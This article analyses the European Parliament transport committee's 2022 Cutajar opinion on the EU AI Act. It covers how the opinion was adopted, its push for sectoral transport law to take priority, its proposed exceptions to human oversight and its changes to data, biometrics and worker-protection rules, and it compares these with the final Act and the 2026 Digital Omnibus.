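# The European Parliament Transport Committee's position on artificial intelligence in transport (the Cutajar opinion)

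## What the Cutajar opinion is and how it was adopted

The Cutajar opinion is a set of 142 amendments to the European Union's draft law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. The European Parliament's Committee on Transport and Tourism (TRAN) adopted it on 12 July 2022 and sent it to the two committees preparing Parliament's position on the law. Josianne Cutajar, a Maltese member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), steered it through the committee as "rapporteur for opinion". The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022), is part of the AI Act's legislative file, numbered 2021/0106(COD).

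The European Commission proposes EU laws of this kind, and Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then amend and adopt them. Inside Parliament, a lead committee drafts the position, and other committees with a stake in the subject can send it opinions. The committees on internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) shared the lead on the AI Act. TRAN, which covers road, rail, air and water transport as well as tourism, was among the committees that sent an opinion. Cutajar said the aim was to give the transport sector a voice on the law.

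The text is often wrongly described as an own-initiative report from 2020 or 2021 with its own plenary resolution. The error about the type of document matters more than the error about the date, because the type determines whose view the text expresses.

### Opinions and own-initiative reports

A committee writes an own-initiative report when no legislative proposal is before it. It first needs permission from the Conference of Presidents, which includes Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups. The report must contain a motion for a resolution, which goes to plenary, the sitting of all members. If plenary adopts the motion, it becomes the position of the whole Parliament, but it isn't binding. Rules 53 and 54 of the May 2023 edition of the rules of procedure set out this process (European Parliament, 2023). Maurer and Wolf, who studied own-initiative reports for Parliament's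 constitutional affairs committee, argue that people underrate them. Parliament has almost no formal power to initiate legislation, and these reports give it an informal way to shape the EU's agenda.

Rule 56 governs opinions. When the subject is a proposed law, an opinion consists of amendments to that law and contains no motion for a resolution. The lead committee must vote on the amendments but can reject all of them, and it then annexes the opinion to its own report. At the time of the AI Act, the rules barred a committee in TRAN's position from tabling its amendments again in plenary, so plenary never had a Cutajar text to vote on. Parliament has since changed this, and under the version of the rule that the European Parliament (2025) published in July 2025, a committee may take its rejected amendments to plenary itself. TRAN therefore had less leverage in 2022 than it would have under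 the newer rule.

In 2022, a committee giving an opinion could have a stronger position if it was an "associated" committee. Under Rule 57, the lead committee had to accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote when they concerned matters within that committee's exclusive competence. The Croatian version of TRAN's minutes, the European Parliament's *Zapisnik sa sjednice održane 11. srpnja 2022* (2022), lists the committees giving opinions on the AI Act, with an asterisk beside those for industry, culture and legal affairs but not beside TRAN. In such lists, the asterisk usually indicates associated status.

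The Cutajar opinion is a legislative opinion on the AI Act, not an own-initiative report. The European Parliament's *TRAN Activity Report 2019-2024* (2024), which the committee's secretariat compiled, lists the AI Act among the legislative opinions, with Cutajar as rapporteur. It also lists eleven own-initiative reports for the five-year term, on roadworthiness testing, road safety, rail signalling, long-distance passenger rail, electric aviation, cleaner shipping, ports, inland waterways, the trans-European transport network, urban mobility and sustainable tourism. A few touch on automation, but none is about AI.

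The confusion is understandable because TRAN also gave opinions on three of the legal affairs committee's own-initiative files on AI, which have 2020 numbers. Other members wrote those opinions. Cutajar did write a TRAN opinion on a 2020 own-initiative file, but it was about digital services. The terminology is also confusing, because Cutajar's introduction to the AI Act opinion refers to "the Rapporteur's report", and the Brussels news service that covered the vote called the opinion a "report for opinion".

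### The AI Act's basic design

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law is horizontal, meaning that one set of rules covers AI in every sector, and risk-based, meaning that riskier systems face stricter obligations. It bans a small number of practices, imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems and some transparency duties on systems such as chatbots, and leaves most other AI to voluntary codes of conduct.

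The high-risk category matters most for transport. Under the Commission's recital 27 (a recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law but imposes no duties), only systems with a significant harmful impact on people's health, safety or fundamental rights count as high-risk. Providers must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among others, before selling such a system.

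Annex II of the proposal lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent check before sale. A safety component is a part whose failure endangers people or property. The AI Act applies directly to products under the laws in Section A of the annex, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Section B lists eight laws, mostly on transport: civil aviation security, aviation safety, motor vehicles (two laws), motorcycles, tractors, marine equipment and railways. The AI Act applies indirectly here, through Articles 75 to 82 of the proposal, which add a sentence to each law requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed technical rules under that law.

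AI can also be high-risk because of its purpose, whatever product it comes in, and Annex III lists these purposes. Two entries are relevant here. Point 2(a) covers safety components used in managing and operating road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Another entry covers employment, including software that allocates tasks to workers or monitors them.

Automatic emergency braking in a lorry falls under Section B, so the vehicle-approval rules govern it. The software that runs a city's traffic lights and the app that assigns jobs to couriers can both be high-risk under Annex III. Most of TRAN's requests concern the boundaries between these legal arrangements.

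### From the Commission's proposal to TRAN's text

Parliament announced on 7 June 2021 that the proposal had gone to IMCO and LIBE, with TRAN among the committees giving opinions. On 11 October, TRAN held a joint hearing on AI and transport with AIDA, Parliament's special committee on AI. TRAN appointed Cutajar, a substitute member of the committee, on 4 November.

The draft came out on 29 March 2022 as the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022). In its introduction Cutajar set out three aims:

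- The AI Act should not impose double or conflicting obligations on transport companies that already answer to sectoral legislation, the EU law written for each mode of transport. In some instances sectoral law should prevail.
- EU rules should respect the international standards on which cross-border transport depends, partly to keep European companies competitive.
- The law should leave room for research, so that AI under test in a controlled environment, and not yet on the market, stays outside its scope.

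Thirteen organisations gave Cutajar input, according to a list at the end of the adopted opinion. Eight were companies or business associations: Google, Amazon, Airbus, Hitachi, Ericsson, the American Chamber of Commerce, and the lobby groups for Europe's car makers and car-parts suppliers. Three were public bodies: two Commission departments and the EU's aviation safety agency. The other two were the European consumer organisation BEUC and the transport workers' federation ETF. The list doesn't include what each organisation asked for, so we can't tell from it whose wording ended up in the text.

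TRAN discussed the draft on 20 April. By July the document had grown from 43 pages to 70, and several changes went beyond detail.

The committee's clearest addition to Cutajar's draft was the environment. The draft had kept the Commission's opening list of protected interests (health, safety and fundamental rights), and the committee added the environment to that list and to the recital that defines high-risk systems. It also inserted a new recital on the energy and raw materials that AI consumes and, in its final text, asked the Commission to evaluate AI's energy use every two years.

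Members also toned down some of the draft's enthusiasm. Cutajar had written that biometrics "will vastly benefit" travellers, citing retina scans for opening cars and facial recognition at check-in. Members changed "will" to "may" and removed the examples. The draft also urged the EU to strive for global standards for each mode of transport. The final text still calls for the EU to help set global standards, but adds that these should match European standards as far as possible and comply with EU law. Members kept the research exemption, but added that health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy must also be protected.

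The committee rewrote the draft's recital on aviation in ordinary legislative language. The draft version opened with "Notes for example that" and went on to "stress" a need, which is how Parliament writes resolutions, not laws.

The "short justification" that introduces the adopted opinion is still Cutajar's text from March. It includes none of these changes and doesn't mention the environmental amendments. Under Rule 56, the rapporteur alone is responsible for it, so TRAN's position is in the amendments rather than the justification.

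Cutajar also worked on the AI Act outside TRAN. *Activities of Josianne CUTAJAR related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page from Parltrack, a project that tracks members' work, lists 20 amendments under Cutajar's name in the industry committee, all dated 31 March 2022, two days after the TRAN draft. Some repeat that draft almost word for word, while others make entirely different proposals. One called for mandatory codes of conduct for all AI systems, which seems at odds with the TRAN introduction, where Cutajar praised the Act for regulating only the applications that pose a threat. The industry committee amendments are not part of the TRAN opinion.

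### The committee vote

TRAN voted on the morning of 12 July 2022. The roll call in the minutes gives 37 votes in favour, 1 against and 4 abstentions.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew (liberal) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 4 | 0 | 0 |
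| The Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identity and Democracy (nationalist right) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **37** | **1** | **4** |

Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Josianne Cutajar's report for opinion adopted* (2022), a news brief from the same day, gives four votes against and one abstention. It swapped the two figures. The roll call lists members by name and places the four from Identity and Democracy under "abstention".

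Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of The Left, cast the only vote against. She was the only member of her group in the roll call, so her vote is weak evidence of the group's position. Elena Kountoura, also of The Left, spoke at the meeting that afternoon but does not appear in the vote. The minutes list no speakers on the item, and there is no recorded reason for Konečná's dissent or the four abstentions.

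The majority ran from the Greens to the conservatives, which suggests that the opinion's main line, with its preference for sectoral law, did not divide the committee along left-right lines. But the committee voted only once, on a package of 142 amendments. The minutes contain no roll call on any individual amendment, so members could easily have disagreed on particular points without it showing in the result.

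### The plenary votes on the AI Act

The amendments went from TRAN to IMCO and LIBE, where Brando Benifei (S&D) and Dragoş Tudorache (Renew) were drafting Parliament's position. Cutajar spoke in the plenary debate on 13 June 2023, and the next day Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote gave Parliament's negotiators their mandate for talks with the member states.

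The two sides reached a deal in December 2023. On 13 March 2024 plenary approved the resulting law with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*; Euronews, 2024). The TRAN opinion fed into both this vote and the earlier plenary vote, in which members voted on the AI Act as a whole. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

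## Whether transport safety law or the AI Act should govern AI in transport

The Cutajar opinion's central claim is that transport's own safety laws should come first and the AI Act should fill only the gaps they leave. TRAN put this into two recitals in the text that the European Parliament published in July 2022. Recital 5b limits the AI Act to high-risk transport applications that sectoral legislation doesn't already cover and that could harm people or the environment. Recital 29 adds that "transport sectoral legislation should prevail over this Regulation".

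Recital 5b excludes a system from the AI Act if a transport law covers it, whereas Recital 29 allows both laws to apply and gives the transport law priority where they conflict. TRAN also left open what it means for a law to "cover" a system. Vehicle-approval law covers a car's steering, for example, but doesn't necessarily cover every risk that AI in the steering creates. Much of the disagreement about sectoral priority stems from this ambiguity.

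### TRAN's reasons

TRAN's main reason was that transport already has strict safety regimes. Recital 5b points out that lawmakers have regulated the sector closely because accidents kill people. Cars, trains, aircraft and marine equipment generally need approval before use, and the authorities that grant it know the failures typical of their field. Cutajar argued in the introduction that a law written for every sector might not provide all the measures each mode of transport needs.

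A second reason was that ships and aircraft cross borders and manufacturers sell the same models around the world. Recital 13 links common standards to interoperability between vehicles, infrastructure and intelligent systems. Under the same recital, regular reviews of the AI Act should take account of updated transport standards. The international nature of transport is a good reason to make EU requirements compatible with global ones, but a weaker reason to leave out AI requirements where the global standards don't deal with AI.

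The third was the cost of double obligations. A manufacturer might have to document and certify one braking system twice, for two authorities. TRAN warned in recital 29 that such duplication would create legal uncertainty and slow the uptake of new technology, but gave no figures. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) makes a similar case for other regulated products. It cites a Commission analysis that estimates that a high-risk system costs a small or medium-sized company up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. These are the costs of complying with the AI Act, not the added cost of complying twice, and companies would still bear much of them if sectoral law took over the same requirements in full.

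The experts' testimony at the joint hearing in October 2021 does not favour either transport safety law or the AI Act. Mangin reports in *MEPs put safety centre stage with artificial intelligence in transport* that the experts wanted a real legal framework and harmonised European rules before AI came into wide use. Nadina Iacob of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, said the greatest risk would be to have no policy at all. When Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, asked whether autonomous vehicles and human drivers could share the road, the experts mainly said that experience and extensive studies were lacking. Their testimony supports having rules, and perhaps the call by the Green member Tilly Metz for more testing before sale.

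### How the AI Act reaches Section B products

The Commission's 2021 proposal already kept most of the AI Act away from vehicles, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. For a high-risk system in one of these Section B products, it worked like this:

1. Article 2(2) switches off the AI Act except for Article 84, under which the Commission periodically reviews the Act.
2. The clauses that Articles 75 to 82 insert into the sectoral laws bring the high-risk requirements back in indirectly, when the Commission writes certain detailed rules (known as delegated and implementing acts).
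3. The manufacturer then follows the sectoral rules, and the sectoral authority checks compliance.

The Commission, not manufacturers, must take the requirements "into account". This duty takes effect only when the Commission next writes relevant rules, and the proposal set no date for doing so.

TRAN kept this structure but tried to tighten it in two ways. It added the phrase "without interfering with existing governance", which the Commission had used only in a recital, to the inserted clauses. It also specified in the aviation clauses that the Commission should take "only" the high-risk requirements into account. Apparently by oversight, it did not amend Article 77, which covers motorcycles.

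Recital 29, by contrast, calls for amending the sectoral laws to integrate the AI Act's provisions within 24 months of the Act's entry into force. Cutajar's draft, published in March 2022, had no deadline. The addition shows that the committee saw a risk of delay. But recitals impose no duties, the committee put no matching deadline in the articles, and the recital calls for amendments only "if required". If the deadline had been binding, it would have expired on 1 August 2026.

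### Two examples: a lane-keeping system and traffic signals

Some cars use a camera to read the lane markings and software to steer the car back when it drifts. This software is a safety component because its failure could send the car off the road. Since cars are Section B products, the manufacturer seeks approval under vehicle law and has no direct duties under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The AI Act adds little to vehicle safety law. It inserts one clause into Article 5 of the vehicle-approval regulation, under which the Commission updates the list of technical acts that vehicles must meet, and another into Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation, which deals with automated vehicles. It adds no such clause to Article 7 of the General Safety Regulation, which requires new cars to have emergency lane-keeping. The Commission must therefore consider the AI requirements when it writes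 Article 11 rules for self-driving cars, but not when it revises the Article 7 rules for emergency lane-keeping.

Software that adjusts a city's traffic signals isn't part of a vehicle, so Section B doesn't apply to it. It falls under the road-traffic entry in Annex III, so the full set of requirements applies directly to the provider.

TRAN's text would have changed the most for traffic management systems. Recital 34 of the opinion names traffic management control systems as examples of what Annex III should cover. Amendment 142 then removes much of that coverage by limiting the category to systems whose failure would directly cause significant harm, and by exempting any that harmonisation legislation or "sectorial regulation" already governs. The EU has a directive on intelligent transport systems, but it deals mainly with data and interoperable services. A provider could have argued that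 the directive regulates its software, and so avoided the AI Act without any authority testing the AI.

Amendment 57 adds another exemption by removing the high-risk label from systems that only make recommendations which a person must turn into decisions. Software that proposes a signal plan to an operator would be exempt, even if the operator accepts every plan.

### The four transport modes

**Aviation** gets the most attention in the opinion. Recital 5c describes the work of the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose AI roadmap sorts systems into three levels:

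- AI that assists a human
- AI that cooperates with a human
- full automation

TRAN used this as its model of sector-specific oversight. The levels are helpful because they link the safeguards to how much control a person has given up. In 2022, though, EASA had guidance and a roadmap but no binding AI rules. It published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025, more than three years after TRAN cited its work as a reason for restraint.

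For road transport, the opinion names the existing laws but describes no AI-specific regime. The Commission adopted one in August 2022, about three weeks after the vote. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out how to approve the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, initially in small series. Manufacturers have to show that the system handles traffic scenarios safely, run a safety management system and report on performance in service. The regulation is good evidence for TRAN's view that specialists can write more useful rules than those in a general law. It also predates the AI Act by two years, so the Commission had no duty to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing it.

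The opinion covers rail only as one of the regulated modes and through the clause added to the rail interoperability directive. The EU's 2023 specifications for train control cover automatic train operation with a driver on board, which need not involve AI. AI that spots obstacles on the track raises different questions, such as whether its training images included fog and snow.

**Maritime** transport gets equally brief treatment, but the case for global standards is strongest here because the EU's marine equipment directive is based on International Maritime Organization (IMO) rules. The IMO has been preparing a code for autonomous ships. Its 2025 timetable called for a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force in 2032. On that timetable, the EU would have to wait until ten years after TRAN's vote for binding global rules.

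The principle that "sectoral legislation should prevail" would have different effects across transport modes, because they are at different stages in regulating AI. It would protect AI rules that are still being developed in aviation, but in rail it would mostly protect general safety rules that contain little about AI.

### The case against sectoral priority

The strongest objection to relying on sectoral law is that vehicle and aircraft approval exists mainly to prevent physical harm, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. For example, a pedestrian detector that performs well on average but misses wheelchair users more often could pass a track test that uses a standard dummy. The AI Act's requirement for representative data is aimed at this kind of fault.

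The duty to take the requirements into account also leaves the Commission discretion. It could consider the data requirements, decide that they suit a sector badly and adopt a weaker version. The clauses cover only the technical requirements for high-risk systems, so even copying all of these would not bring in other parts of the AI Act, such as registration in a public database.

The other worry is delay, since sectoral rules can take years to catch up with AI. If "covered" in recital 5b means only that some transport law applies to a product, the AI Act would not apply to that product in the meantime. TRAN's deadline suggests that the committee took this risk seriously.

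Defenders of sectoral law have a good reply on enforcement. A public authority must approve a car before sale and authorities can order recalls, whereas many providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Moving from vehicle law to the AI Act could therefore weaken checks on crash risk. But this reply applies only to the risks that vehicle law examines. It justifies giving the job to transport authorities, provided they are also given the missing requirements and a date.

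### What ended up in the AI Act

The law adopted in 2024 moves the Section B list to Annex I and the inserted clauses to Articles 102 to 109.

| | TRAN opinion (2022) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions that apply to Section B products | Article 84 on review | Article 6(1) on classification, Articles 102 to 109, Article 112 on review, and in some cases Article 57 on test environments |
| Clauses added to most sectoral laws | Take AI requirements into account "without interfering with existing governance" | Take AI requirements into account |
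| Clauses added to aviation law | Take "only" those requirements into account and respect the existing certification system | Take AI requirements into account |
| General priority for transport law | Yes, in recital 29 | No |
| Deadline for integrating the requirements | 24 months, in recital 29 | None |
| Safety components in road-traffic management | High-risk only above a harm threshold and if no other law regulates them | High-risk, without those two conditions |

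The final Article 2(2) closely resembles TRAN's version. Both replace the Commission's list of eight laws with a reference to Section B. But this wording already appears in a compromise text that the Council of the EU (2021) circulated in November 2021, four months before Cutajar's draft. The draft matches the Council's text almost word for word, as do TRAN's definition of a product manufacturer and its final definition of an AI system. TRAN probably borrowed from the Council, or both used a common source.

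TRAN made one change of its own to Article 2(2). The Council text and Cutajar's draft covered systems classified as high-risk under Article 6(1), and the committee widened this to all of Article 6, probably because it had split that article into new paragraphs and moved safety components into the second. But Article 6 also covers the systems listed in Annex III, so the exclusion might have applied to software that monitors a lorry driver's work, if someone could show that it was "related to" the lorry. The final Act refers to Article 6(1).

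Article 112(12), which governs later changes affecting Section B laws, is more likely to show TRAN's influence. It requires those changes to take account of each sector's specific features and its existing governance, assessment and enforcement. TRAN's amendment 140 is very similar but stricter, because it would have banned any overlap. But the key phrases come from the Commission's original recital 29, so any committee could have reused them.

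The traffic exemption got further than most of TRAN's ideas. Parliament's June 2023 position also exempted traffic systems that sectoral law regulates, and it extended the category to rail and air traffic. Neither change survived the negotiations. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the member states' December 2022 position narrowed the category differently, counting only safety components that guarantee the integrity of critical infrastructure. Recital 55 of the final Act describes such components as protective systems that the infrastructure does not need to function. A module that prevents conflicting green lights seems to fit this description, but software that only sets the timing may not, so the status of the example city's signals depends on what the AI does.

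### The Digital Omnibus and TRAN's 2026 letter

The debate resumed in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. This time it was over whether to extend the Section B model to other products. In its opinion, included in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), the legal affairs committee proposed moving machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid double regulation. In the negotiations, Parliament sought to move all the Section A laws to Section B. According to a paper by the Council of the EU (2026), the member states did not support this.

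TRAN contributed a letter, which it adopted on 18 March 2026 with Vivien Costanzo as rapporteur. The letter contained no amendments, and the lead committees adopted their report the same day, so it had little chance of changing that report.

In the letter, TRAN was more cautious about sectoral law than in its 2022 opinion. It still praised vehicle-approval law as a strong, harmonised regime for automated driving, and welcomed an extension of real-world testing to Section B products. But it no longer asked for transport law to prevail. It supported applying the AI requirements to rules under seven more articles of the aviation regulation, which cover areas such as ground handling and the medical assessment of air traffic controllers. It also acknowledged that differences between transport modes and member states "may result in uneven application of AI-related safeguards".

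Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), a summary by a public-private partnership on intelligent transport, describes a compromise under which the Commission may adjust certain AI Act requirements where an overlapping product-safety law gives equal or better protection. This test is more careful than TRAN's because it depends on how much protection the other law gives, not just on whether such a law exists.

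The new law also narrows the meaning of "safety component" by excluding systems that serve only convenience, performance or general assistance. TRAN had also wanted a narrower definition, limited to parts whose failure endangers people or property. A lane-keeping system would be hard to exclude under either definition, because a steering error can kill even if the maker markets the system as a comfort feature.

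The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to Annex III systems, including those in traffic management, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. ERTICO gives vehicle safety components as an example of the second group, but vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, so the AI Act's requirements will not apply directly to carmakers from that date. When carmakers must meet them still depends on when the Commission writes them into vehicle law.

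## Human oversight, data, workers and skills

The Cutajar opinion's most contestable position is that human oversight should give way where it makes an AI system less safe. The AI Act requires that people be able to understand and supervise a high-risk system and, where needed, override or stop it. The Commission included this requirement in Article 14 of its 2021 proposal, with no safety exception.

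### The exception to human oversight

Cutajar's draft, which the European Parliament published in March 2022, added an exception to the human oversight requirement. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system "unless human supervision compromises the safety" of that system. The attached justification argued that the degree of oversight should depend on the risks, the level of automation and the context. It cited no evidence, and the exception set no standard of proof.

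The committee set a stricter test for the exception to human oversight. The adopted amendments, which the European Parliament published in July 2022, require "clear evidence" that human intervention compromises safety. Recital 48 similarly requires clear evidence that oversight adds no value and could even harm health, safety and fundamental rights. But members also extended the exception to the power to override a system and to the stop button, neither of which Cutajar's draft had changed.

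| Article 14 | Commission (2021) | Cutajar's draft (March 2022) | TRAN (July 2022) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can oversee the system | Always | Unless supervision compromises safety | Unless clear evidence shows that intervention compromises safety | Always |
| People can override its output | Yes | Unchanged | Unless clear evidence shows more risk or worse performance | Yes |
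| People can stop it | Yes | Unchanged | Same exception, with fail-safe and manual modes added | Yes, and it must halt in a safe state |
| What overseers must understand | The system's capacities and limits, "fully" | Unchanged | The same, to an "appropriate" degree | The same, "properly" |

"Performance" is the loosest word in TRAN's version. Almost any human intervention slows a system down, so a provider could have argued that a stop button harms performance even when nobody's safety is at stake. The switch from "supervision" to "intervention" also caused a problem, because evidence that taking control of a system is dangerous would have removed the duty to make it open to supervision at all, even though supervision can mean only watching.

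TRAN also didn't say who would judge the evidence. Article 14 sets a requirement for how systems are designed, so the provider would have assessed it first, often with no outside check before sale.

The committee also kept Cutajar's addition that overseers should be able to tell when the system's decision is preferable to human oversight. This is reasonable as training advice, but it is hard to teach alongside the Commission's requirement that overseers stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

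### A driver in an imminent collision

Recital 48 of the draft used an imminent accident as an example of when a human might or might not need to take back control. The committee removed the example but kept the principle that EU standards, and international ones where applicable, should determine when the human prevails.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when it detects a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 56 metres to stop, so it just avoids the lorry. Now suppose the driver looks up, grabs the controls and delays the braking by half a second. Because of this intervention, the car travels 15 metres before braking and hits the lorry at about 48 km/h.

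In another version, the software misclassifies the lorry as a road sign and doesn't brake. The driver sees the lorry from 150 metres away and has time to stop, but the car will hit it at full speed if the driver can't override the software.

The driver and the software can each be wrong, and neither can reliably detect this at the time. An override exists for the rare occasions when the software is wrong, and tests are likely to contain few of these. Tests might therefore show that intervention makes things worse on average, because the software is usually right. Such "clear evidence" would be a poor reason to remove the override altogether, but a better reason to limit it in defined circumstances.

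International vehicle rules already take the narrower approach. Under UN Regulation No 157, the 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping, the driver can normally override the system by steering or by braking harder than the system does. The system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. After signalling the driver to take over, the system normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car. This design rule doesn't show how well a distracted driver will perform.

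This regulation supports TRAN's view that technical standards should settle such cases, but it weakens the argument for an exception in Article 14. Cars are Section B products, so Article 14 doesn't bind their makers directly. The exception would have applied directly to Annex III systems, such as software that manages workers or identifies faces. People overseeing these systems usually have more than two seconds to decide, so the collision argument does little to justify removing their powers.

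TRAN's amendment 57, which removes the high-risk label from systems that only make recommendations, would have widened the gap. A provider could have avoided all the high-risk requirements by leaving the final decision to a person, or avoided human oversight by showing that human involvement would make the system worse.

### What the final Act requires

Parliament kept part of TRAN's idea going into the final negotiations. Its June 2023 position included an exception to the stop-button requirement where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance. The final Article 14 has no such exception. It requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and gives overseers their powers "as appropriate and proportionate". This is close to the reasoning in Cutajar's justification, and it lets a provider adapt the form of oversight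 without abandoning it.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A traffic control centre therefore couldn't assign oversight to an untrained employee.

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendment left the human oversight duty for Annex III systems unchanged. For vehicles and other Section B products, recital 27 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) states, without giving a date, that sectoral laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Those articles include the rules on data and human oversight.

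### What "human-centric" meant to Cutajar

Cutajar's public statements suggest that "human-centric" mainly referred to who should benefit from AI and who should answer for it. MaltaToday's *EP artificial intelligence legislation must remain human-centric, Cutajar says* covers a speech on a separate Parliament report, about the digital single market. In it, Cutajar said that AI in transport could cut emissions, make roads safer and improve mobility for people with disabilities, and that "no one should be left behind". Cutajar also called consumer protection, data privacy, non-discrimination and transparency "non-negotiable".

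On this understanding, an exception to human oversight can still be human-centric. If a machine protects passengers better than a driver does, keeping the driver in charge upholds the principle of oversight but makes passengers less safe. But safety is only one of the interests Cutajar lists, and a system that is safer without a human can still treat people unfairly.

The exception fits less well with what Cutajar said in a later MaltaToday interview, *Meet your S&D MEP*, which the MEP's political group sponsored. Cutajar asked who would be responsible if a system such as San Francisco's self-driving taxis hurt or killed someone, and argued for external rules over industry self-regulation. TRAN's exception, however, would have left the provider to make the first judgment about its own system.

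### Data quality

Article 10 of the Commission's proposal required the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Most large datasets cannot meet this requirement if it is taken literally. A pedestrian detector may learn from millions of images in which people have marked the pedestrians by hand, and some of those marks will be wrong. The images also cannot include every street, coat and weather condition.

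Cutajar's draft therefore required only that data be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". The committee agreed but garbled the wording of the article, which calls for data that is "free of errors and to the best extent possible and as complete as possible". Read strictly, this restores the absolute ban on errors. Recital 44 shows that members did not intend this, because there the qualifier clearly applies to errors.

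The change is sensible, though the dispute will now be over what counts as possible. A wealthy carmaker can pay three people to check every image, while a small supplier may not be able to. "Best extent possible" is still a demanding standard, stricter than "reasonable effort" would be.

Members also made additions that Cutajar's draft lacked:

- Under recital 44, data should be up to date. This matters on roads, where a system that learned before electric scooters became common may misjudge their speed.
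- Under the same recital, providers should ensure that databases contain adequate data on groups more vulnerable to discrimination, such as people with disabilities.
- Article 10(4) would require data diverse enough to capture the place and conditions in which the system will work.

Other changes weakened the article. The Commission wanted providers to identify "any possible" gaps in their data, but TRAN limited this to gaps that materially increase the risk of harm. A provider would have to know how serious a gap was before it could tell whether it had to look for it. The new recital 5a also warns against unnecessary data collection, mainly for environmental reasons. This could conflict with the call for more data on vulnerable groups.

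The final Article 10 adopts the central change. Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The article doesn't mention up-to-date data or people with disabilities, but it requires data to reflect the setting where the system will be used and providers to check for harmful bias.

Checking an AI system for bias can require sensitive data. Finding out whether a system serves disabled passengers badly, for instance, may require knowing which passengers are disabled, and EU data protection law restricts the use of health data. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. In 2026 the European Union added Article 4a, which extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. A rail operator could now run this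 check itself, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

### Biometrics

The committee toned down the draft's praise of biometrics and removed a passage about in-car sensors that detect stress and prevent drunk driving. The final Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but fatigue does not count as an emotion under recital 18. A haulage company may therefore use a camera to detect a lorry driver falling asleep, but one that scores the driver's mood would probably be illegal.

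The adopted opinion also dropped a less visible but more consequential proposal from Cutajar's draft. The Commission had proposed to ban the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions, including an imminent threat to life or physical safety. The draft would have added threats to health and to "critical infrastructure", which could have covered railway stations and airports. The member states included similar wording in their December 2022 position, but the final Act doesn't extend the exception to infrastructure.

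Under the Commission's text, two people had to confirm a biometric match before anyone acted on it. TRAN added that they must do so "separately", so that the second person doesn't just endorse the first one's answer. The final Article 14 includes this word, but lets EU or national law waive the two-person check in policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate.

### Algorithmic management and the right to object

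Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. Cutajar's draft dealt with it mainly on digital labour platforms, the apps that match workers with jobs. The committee widened recital 17a to cover all transport workers managed using AI, including a bus driver whose employer uses scheduling software. It added "intrusive surveillance" to the listed dangers, alongside unjust scoring and biased data. Members also wanted workers to have a "broad understanding" of how the algorithms work, whereas the draft asked only that they be "aware".

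The committee's most ambitious addition was recital 17b, which had no equivalent in the draft. It sets out a right to object to a decision that AI makes alone or that relies "to a significant degree" on AI, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

Suppose a driver who gets delivery jobs through an app turns down two late-night jobs. The driver then receives fewer offers, and a month later the app suspends the account. Under TRAN's recitals, the driver should be able to learn that refusals lower a worker's ranking, and to object to the suspension.

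But the driver couldn't have enforced any of this, because TRAN put these protections only in recitals. Recital 17b doesn't explain what should happen after an objection. The transparency duty in Article 13 would have helped the company operating the system rather than the driver, since it requires the provider to give information to the "user", which in the 2021 proposal meant that company. According to Parltrack, Cutajar proposed in the industry committee that trade unions have access to the AI Act documentation for systems in their workplaces, but the TRAN opinion doesn't include this.

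Amendment 57 could have undone much of the protection. If a dispatcher had to click "approve" on every job the software suggested, the platform could have argued that the system only made recommendations and wasn't high-risk. The final Act also exempts some Annex III systems that play a minor part in decisions, but never those that profile people. Ranking drivers by their behaviour is likely to count as profiling.

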